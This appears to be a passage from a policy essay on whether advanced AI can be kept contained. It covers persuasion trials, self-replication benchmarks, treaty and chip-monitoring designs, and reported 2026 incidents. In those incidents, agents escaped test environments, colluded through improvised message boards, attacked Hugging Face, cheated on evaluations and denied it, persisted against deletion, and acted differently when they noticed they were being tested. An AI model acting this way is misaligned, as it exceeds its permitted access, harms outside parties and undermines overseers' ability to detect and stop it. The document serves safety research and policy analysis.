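Secrecy is a worse problem, because nobody can check whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument, to boredom or to a wish to warn the public. Yudkowsky's reason for it was that outsiders who knew the winning argument would insist it could never have worked on them, which may be true. The stakes are also unclear. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky describes winning a bet in which the gatekeeper risked $20 and he risked nothing, with no side payment. In the 2002 account of the $20 game, it was Yudkowsky who stood to lose the money. The two accounts may describe different games.

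Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They count against the claim that a determined person can't lose, because some people who expected to hold out gave in. But they could not have shown that gatekeepers are reliable enough for permanent containment. Even if all 26 of Corwin's gatekeepers had refused, and had been a fair sample, the chance of a release in any one game could still have been as high as 11 per cent.

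### Measured persuasion

Randomised trials provide much better measurements, but of changes in opinion, a milder outcome than a release. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They instructed the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved average opinion 11.8 points further than a control condition did. A month after participants' conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

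In these trials, giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, so a contained AI might gain little from studying its gatekeeper's personal weaknesses. Training made a larger difference. A small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o, when a second model picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. A contained system could therefore be highly persuasive long before it became superintelligent.

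In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen and researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. Professional fundraisers moved them by 6.9 points and ordinary people by 4.7. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

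The AI's advantage apparently came from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the other party had lied.

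A gatekeeper has to act, though, and people may change an opinion without acting on it. In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no influence on a new donation decision. Five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

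These figures don't measure how likely a trained gatekeeper is to open a container. The participants had no duty to resist and almost nothing at stake, whereas a gatekeeper knows the danger, starts out firmly opposed and faces a single yes-or-no decision. Knowledge may help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Trained staff would probably resist much better than the participants did, but these trials can't show how much better.

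An average effect is also the wrong measure for a policy meant to last forever, because the policy can fail if one gatekeeper gives way once. Its success depends on how the most persuadable person on the staff responds at the worst moment, perhaps after years of daily conversation, whereas the typical conversation in these trials lasted between 9 and 14 minutes.

The findings suggest some simple precautions. The authority could limit the length and speed of a system's replies, and require a month's wait, with no further contact, between a gatekeeper's decision and any release. It could also require a second gatekeeper to agree. If each gatekeeper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving way in a year, and their failures are independent, the chance that both do is 1 in a million, which would meet the earlier target of 2 in a million per container. But an argument that persuades one trained gatekeeper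 might well persuade the other, in which case the second adds little protection.

### Whether a model could keep itself running

If a system did get out, the harm would depend partly on whether it could survive without its developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built *RepliBench* (2025) to measure this. Its 20 kinds of task cover four abilities: obtaining a copy of the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running there. The Institute tested seven leading models in a sealed environment, using simulated versions of outside services where it could.

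The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on the hardest versions of 9. It had ten tries at each task and needed only one success. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of independent tries has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. It may still be the right standard for judging containment, if a system that fails can try again without anyone noticing.

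RepliBench separately tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself, and it is most informative when models fail. A model that lacks these skills probably can't replicate, but one that has them all may still be unable to combine them. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because some models reported finishing tasks they had never started, and others refused after identifying the environment as simulated.

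Scores have risen quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 kinds of task, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running, and the Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general capability, so an ability that first appears in a guarded model may soon appear in models that anyone can download.

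Tests in 2026 covered the whole sequence. Euronews (2026) reported that Palisade Research, an American group, had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on computers with planted flaws. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that within 12 months the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. Live in the Future pointed out that a competent administrator would have fixed the flaws and that the agents had been explicitly instructed to replicate.

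A guarded AGI would presumably need powerful computers, which limits where an escaped copy could run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), working at Anthropic, tested how far that limit holds for smaller models. They found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights) or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

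Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman treat this result as an upper bound because the devices lacked a normal security check, and they concede, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics object that the experiments don't show self-replication at all because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

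Speed is another limit. A model with 26 billion parameters, spread across 15 cheap television boxes, produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. A model that slow could do little of what people fear from an AGI. Zhou and Freeman nevertheless estimate that such a replicator might double in number within days. At three days per doubling, one copy could become about a thousand in a month if nobody intervened. A containment authority that had planned to watch only data centres would then have to search people's homes too.

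### Ability and inclination

In both the replication tests and the persuasion trials, researchers told the models what to do. In an August 2025 trial described in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four leading models were told to persuade people and complied in every conversation. This shows that the models followed instructions, but not whether a model would try to win over its gatekeeper unasked. The chance that a system escapes by its own efforts is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and tests of ability measure only the chance of success.

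The Institute suggested in the RepliBench announcement that limited capabilities, more than a lack of motivation, might be preventing models from replicating in the wild. It cited experiments in which models tried to evade human control under particular conditions. The Trends Report found no evidence that models had spontaneously tried to replicate. These findings are compatible, because a model that behaves well in ordinary use may still behave badly when researchers set up a situation to tempt it.

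For the Trends Report, the Institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for models that openly planned to underperform on tests, and found none. Even if the search missed nothing, finding none in that many transcripts can show only that the behavior occurs in fewer than about 1 in 900 runs. If escape attempts happened at that rate, there would be more than 50 a day across 500 containers that each did a hundred runs daily.

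Results from 2026 are less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules and most would not admit it when asked. According to the Institute, the forbidden behavior included attacks on systems outside the test, including the one the model was running on. In a separate exercise, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to the Institute's *Incident Report*.

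Cheating on a test is different from trying to replicate, and much of it seems to have been a search for the answer. But the motive may matter little for containment, because a system that leaves its container without permission has escaped, whether it left to look up an answer or to avoid being controlled. A system that left only to look up an answer may be less likely to hide or copy itself.

A model's inclination to misbehave can also depend on whether misbehavior is already under way. The UK AI Security Institute tested four Claude models for sabotage of safety research in two ways. In the first, it gave the model an ordinary task and watched what it did. In the second, it started the model partway through an act of sabotage and checked whether it continued. The second test is particularly relevant to containers where several copies share work, since one copy that misbehaved could pass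 an unfinished plan to the rest.

All of these tests require researchers to see what a model is doing and, ideally, why. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Some models had behaved differently in earlier tests after noticing that they were being evaluated. An authority would therefore have to repeat its tests on every new model, and a good result would be weaker evidence if the model could tell a test from a real chance to leave.

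## Containment failures at AI companies in 2026

The escapes of 2026 were unplanned, so the models were not responding to a staged escape test. In the most serious one, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Both companies published accounts of the incident, and OpenAI let outside researchers read roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

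### From a missing file to an attack

OpenAI traces the case to 8 May, when it unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not open. The agent worked on the task for a long time and tried and failed to reach the internet. Four days later, another agent that was also missing a file left a note asking other agents to share it. More agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that OpenAI had not provided. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline.

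According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access almost at once, in late May, but the leaders of the company's incident response still didn't know in early July how much this mattered. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy traffic knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

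The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service. Two researchers from METR, an independent AI evaluator, and one from Redwood Research later studied the transcripts at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 agents joined the attack. Around 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

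The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Its staff had found the intrusion with help from their AI-based monitoring. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had attacked it but not which model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its own data.

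OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents regained internet access. The alarm was about their activity inside OpenAI's network, where they had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. If they had left that network alone, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to identify the attacker. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

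OpenAI found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and one agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, which also reports that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

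While investigating, its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Zhou and Freeman found that the same model could replicate itself in simplified tests. An authority that contained every model of that ability would need some way to give the victims of an escape access to one.

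OpenAI took longer to shut everything down than to find the cause. It blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July and by 23 July believed it had stopped all work involving the research model and closely related models. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model had already used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues had called for containers whose hardware returns to a clean state after every run, which would prevent this kind of failure.

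OpenAI could at least shut the agents down, because their models were running on its own systems and not on somebody else's hardware.

### The September run

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned runs on hold after that. It began isolating its test environments more strictly, and it required automatic monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It also required staff to pause the activity after the most severe alarms unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

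OpenAI calculated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The people who received the 27 June alarm understood roughly what was happening but let the run continue.

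An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An unreleased model working on a research question in a restricted training environment reached a public chatbot and sent it queries. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

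Detection time had fallen from eleven days to 15 minutes. Stopping the run still took about five times as long as the 30-minute rule would have allowed, if the rule covered this alarm. At the average pace of the July attack, the agents could have taken about 800 actions in that time, though that pace came from hundreds of agents working together. The September agent was apparently only looking for an answer, but a hostile agent would have had the same amount of time to act.

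Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reported that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its new protections on 18 August, 33 days earlier. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the escape to a configuration error and reported on 24 October that training had resumed, about four weeks after the pause began.

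### Other cases

OpenAI's models had also acted without permission elsewhere. In June, agents used a German wiki as a message board. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, when the administrator began deleting their pages, one agent made a backup page meant to outlast the others. TechSpot reports that in the same month an agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read individual patients' records. According to Kahn, OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents after July, including some in which agents put ChatGPT users' private images on the internet.

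According to TechSpot, Anthropic also admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. In a case reported in March, an agent called ROME, built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The blog post *An AI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox and Started Mining Bitcoin* points out that ordinary security systems caught it before any monitoring of the model did. Similarly, a tool that detects unusual use of credentials raised the alarm at OpenAI in July.

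The table compares the cases. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts named above.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Time to detection | Time to stop | Outside harm | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in March | Alibaba-linked team (ROME) | – | – | – | – |
| 26 May to 5 July | OpenAI | A team noticed at about the time it began | About 40 days | Misuse of some Hugging Face users' credentials | Impossible tasks; software flaws; poor escalation of warnings |
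| June (Medicare website) | OpenAI | – (authorities heard in September) | – | Access past a website's restrictions | – |
| From 8 July | OpenAI | 11 days | 12 days for the tests; 21 for the last related model | Break-in at Hugging Face; misuse of accounts on four other services | Unknown software flaws; safeguards switched off; models that cheated and persisted |
| Disclosed in summer | Anthropic | – | – | Three organisations hacked | – |
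| 20 September | OpenAI | 15 minutes | About 2 hours 45 minutes | Queries to a public chatbot | Configuration error; failed automatic shutdown |

The detection times depend heavily on what counts as detection. An OpenAI employee saw something wrong in May, but the delay was nearly two months if detection means that someone with the power to stop the tests understood what was happening. A containment authority would need to use the later moment, because a warning doesn't shorten an escape if it never reaches someone who can act on it.

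### How many escapes there were

The companies mostly chose which cases were published. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Australian officials were not told about the Medicare website incident for about three months. OpenAI's cases are better documented partly because of how much it chose to publish, so the table can't show that OpenAI is worse at containment than its rivals.

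OpenAI, the company under investigation, set limits on even the outside inquiry. It chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the warnings in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it notes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents.

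The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR's researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. They caught it making errors and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agents it was examining, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. METR also says that, while drafting, it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in again. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not have that worry, but they would still need an AI they could trust to read the transcripts.

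The true number of incidents is probably far higher than the published one. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior. The figure includes failed attempts and some episodes from exercises in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave, so it is not a count of escapes. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm.

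Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from such counts without knowing how many runs had no incident. Mills's sources put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands or more. A rate is available for one model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests. But Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could complete the task only by escaping, and the rate in ordinary work could be very different.

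In the July case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments, according to METR. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 per cent of them used the message board. The rest may have behaved better, or may never have found the board. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, which suggests that participation depended largely on opportunity.

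### Bad settings or disobedient models

People who have studied these cases disagree about what went wrong. One view is that the companies ran powerful hacking tools in badly secured environments. Woodward, an expert Scientific American consulted, saw no wholly new hacking method in the July attack and said that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". An opinion piece at Tech Policy Press also draws a lesson more about security than about the models' goals, and argues that no company can secure AI agents alone.

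Much evidence supports this view. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual protections so that the test would measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that when it gave a model ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell more than a hundredfold. The September escape involved a configuration error. OpenAI points out that in the British government tests where agents acted without permission on the live internet, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use it.

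The other view is based on the agents' written reasoning, which shows that many recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. METR found that the instructions for the July tests clearly limited agents to one specified weakness in the target software. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent told it to, as if that agent had the authority to approve it. Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Their refusals made little difference because hundreds of others continued.

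Training seems to have made agents more inclined to overstep their limits. OpenAI found that, over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access and exchanged more forbidden messages. It also found that training rewarded some of the probing. OpenAI has described a similar change in another model, which often kept trying when it reached the limits of its environment, including by looking for ways to act outside it. Its predecessors had stopped and gone back to the user.

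An AI agent can break out of containment without having freedom as a goal. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means that the model's behavior went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that the model had malicious goals of its own.

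The two explanations are compatible, and the July attack requires both. OpenAI had tested its environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, so careless settings can't fully account for it. But a disobedient agent could not have escaped from a container without flaws. Persistent agents make flaws more dangerous because they are more likely to find them. A mistake in most software can go unnoticed for years because nobody happens to look for it, whereas thousands of agents stuck on impossible tasks are constantly searching for any way forward.

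If the security explanation is right, a policy that allows no escapes requires people to configure every container correctly, at every developer, for as long as the policy lasts. Even a small yearly chance of error accumulates over that time. OpenAI made its September mistake a month after announcing a security overhaul, while the industry was watching it. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, and that security researchers see simple fixes for parts of it. Other executives doubt that companies can prevent all such behavior, because they would have to anticipate every method a model might try.

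If disobedience is the main problem, better training could reduce the number of attempts. But even a hundredfold reduction from July's 700 agents would leave seven, and in July one agent's discovery was enough for hundreds of others to follow within hours. Keeping agents fully apart might therefore achieve more than making each one somewhat more obedient.

OpenAI designed these environments for research, which is one strong reason to think a purpose-built container would do better. Its agents needed software to do their work, so it connected them to shared services, and it ran tens of thousands of agents at once. Permanent isolation with a few vetted users would remove most of those conveniences. It would also prevent much of the useful work, and staff would be under pressure to restore the conveniences one at a time. An inspector could detect some of these changes by examining the container's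 settings, but would also need the transcripts to learn whether the system inside was looking for a way out.

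## Designs for monitoring every AGI developer

Inspectors can examine a container only if they know it exists. To cover every developer, a containment authority would need to find, anywhere in the world, large collections of AI chips, the training runs on those chips, stored copies of the weights, and research that makes an AGI cheaper to build.

Chips are by far the easiest of these to watch. As Aguirre points out, software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can change instantly, none of which is true of hardware. The weights of even a very large model fit on a hard drive or two. By contrast, 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that people in this field use as a unit of computing power, draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

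Few companies can make such chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. China is developing its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks may not last.

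Watching chips also gives inspectors a view of training, because the number of calculations in a run depends on how many chips work on it and for how long. A developer can estimate that number before starting. Nobody can do the same for a model's abilities, which become clear only after training, when it may be too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the main reason for using compute thresholds, while admitting that they track ability only roughly. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and where Scher and colleagues work.)

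Weights and research are much harder to watch. Nobody has a way to count the copies of a file. An authority could make stolen weights less useful by controlling the chips that can run them, but Zhou and Freeman's experiment with television boxes suggests that this works only for large models. As for research, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track, but that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that nobody is breaking a research ban, and ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

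### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a complete treaty with fifteen articles. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. They want the halt to begin before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research.

In one design, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. They would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus and could admit other members later. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of setting standards, tracking chips and collecting reports. Its director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. American and Chinese intelligence agencies, rather than a world agency, would do much of the checking, with each country independently monitoring the other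 and everyone else.

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need permission, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 calculations. These limits are low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. To get permission for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to hand over all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would each have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list.

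Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. States would have 120 days to register their clusters. After that, they would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had watched them being destroyed. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

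Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. There they could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could also require slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so chips on slow cables could run models but not train them. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

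The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level and when the authorities should have found them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 calculations | Deadline for finding it | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
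| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadline for finding each one falls at about the time it could finish a banned run, so the schedule has almost no slack. If training a dangerous model took only a tenth as many calculations, clusters of every size could finish long before their deadlines.

Limits on training would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. The agreement therefore also restricts research on better general training methods, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. States could not fund, teach or publish research in the banned category. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.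 Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it.

A state that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would then have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The Council would also have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would not learn what was there.

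Whistleblowers might fill part of that gap. The agreement would cancel any contract that forbids them to report violations, give them anonymous ways to do so, and offer them and their families asylum. It wouldn't offer money, because states might see that as paying citizens to betray their country.

A state under suspicion has five days to explain itself. The Council can then require more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures fail, or there is no time for them, any member with credible evidence may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, provided it acts proportionately and announces what would make it stop. Members agree in advance not to retaliate. The same rules apply to states that never joined or that leave. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge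 that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### Whether the agreement would be enough

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence] if implemented today". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the conference version, published in July, but cautioned that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

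The claim depends heavily on the word "today". In August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on stopping new training. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments will also have to control how people use it. They describe such controls as more invasive and don't know how hard the monitoring would be. Models have become much more capable since August 2025, so an agreement adopted now would probably need those controls from the start.

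Even for 2025, the claim was partly a guess. MIRI admits that nobody knows how many calculations it would take to train a superintelligence, and says the world would be "taking a gamble" that 10^24 is too few. It also thinks that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. It defends the limit by arguing that people who know there is a cliff ahead in the fog should brake even if they don't know how far away it is. That is a good argument for a low limit, but it can't show that this limit is low enough.

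Scher and colleagues concede several other weaknesses. A few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI unnoticed. Military data centres might receive lighter inspections than civilian ones. The agreement lets existing chips keep running, so a state that openly broke it might succeed before others could respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay such a state by a decade or more. They also accept that governments could abuse the monitoring powers, though they think the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny.

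### Containing AGI or never building it

The MIRI agreement aims to prevent anyone from creating a system that would need containment. It does nothing to confine the models already in public use.

An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), comes closest to permanent containment. Under it, a single international institution would build all advanced AI, and such work would be banned everywhere else. The institution's facility would be among the most secure on Earth and have no internet connection. Staff would undergo strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and each would know only part of the work. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, redesign them to be provably safe, and only then build more capable ones. Member states would share the results, starting with scientific discoveries from narrow systems.

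MAGIC would still not keep AGI contained forever, because Hausenloy and colleagues expected member states to deploy general systems eventually if the consortium judged them safe enough. They also considered replacing the one facility with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, because a monopoly might be slow to innovate. A network would weaken containment. If each site had a 0.1 per cent chance of an escape each year, nine sites would have only about a 64 per cent chance of going fifty years without one, compared with 95 per cent for a single site.

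Aguirre's plan of March 2025 relies more on the chips. It would cap training at 10^27 calculations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. It would also cap running models at 10^20 calculations per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. To close a loophole, a smaller model's training count would include the calculations that went into any larger model that helped train it.

Aguirre would enforce the caps with security features like those that let owners lock a stolen phone. A chip can sign messages with a stored secret key, so a regulator can send it a question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. Manufacturers could also make chips that connect only to approved chips, or that stop after a set amount of work until the regulator renews their licence. With these controls, inspectors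 would have to visit far fewer buildings.

Aguirre thinks software updates could provide many of these controls on existing chips, though robust versions would need new hardware. Scher and colleagues are more cautious and expect it to take two to five years to develop controls that a competent state could not secretly defeat, and more time to get them into the world's chips. Until then, they want inspectors on site.

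Aguirre's caps would prevent superintelligence, but he doubts that they would stop a powerful AGI unless they were quite low, so he relies on the law to discourage companies from building one. A company that made a highly autonomous, general and capable system would be liable for any harm it did, even if the company had taken every precaution. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. An AGI would still be legal if its developer could satisfy regulators that it was safe and controllable.

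People who doubt that containment will hold usually prefer prevention, because a system that doesn't exist can't escape. MIRI says that a dangerous AI, once created, "may be impossible to contain". Aguirre adds that owners who have spent heavily on a finished system will want to use it, and that others will try to steal it. Prevention may also allow more time to respond. A large illegal training project takes months to assemble, and outsiders can interrupt it at any point, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of getting back onto the internet.

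Prevention, however, means giving up whatever a contained AGI could have contributed, including help with making later systems safe. Scher and colleagues consider that help too uncertain to count on, because early AGIs might be unable to solve the problem quickly and might be impossible to control. Containment looks more attractive to someone who thinks people could safely get useful work out of a moderately capable AGI, for example in fields where they can check its answers.

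Both approaches need nearly the same surveillance. MAGIC works only if nobody else is building an advanced AI, and its ban would rely on cloud companies, chip tracking and export controls, much as MIRI's would. A prevention regime still needs complete surveillance and a trustworthy enforcer, though it doesn't need a container that never fails.

### Models that people already have

No design can recall an open-weight model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 calculations by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. The agreement would let people keep using these models and is meant only to stop anyone from improving them much. Someone with sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to declare, could reach the limit for further training in about 73 days and then keep training.

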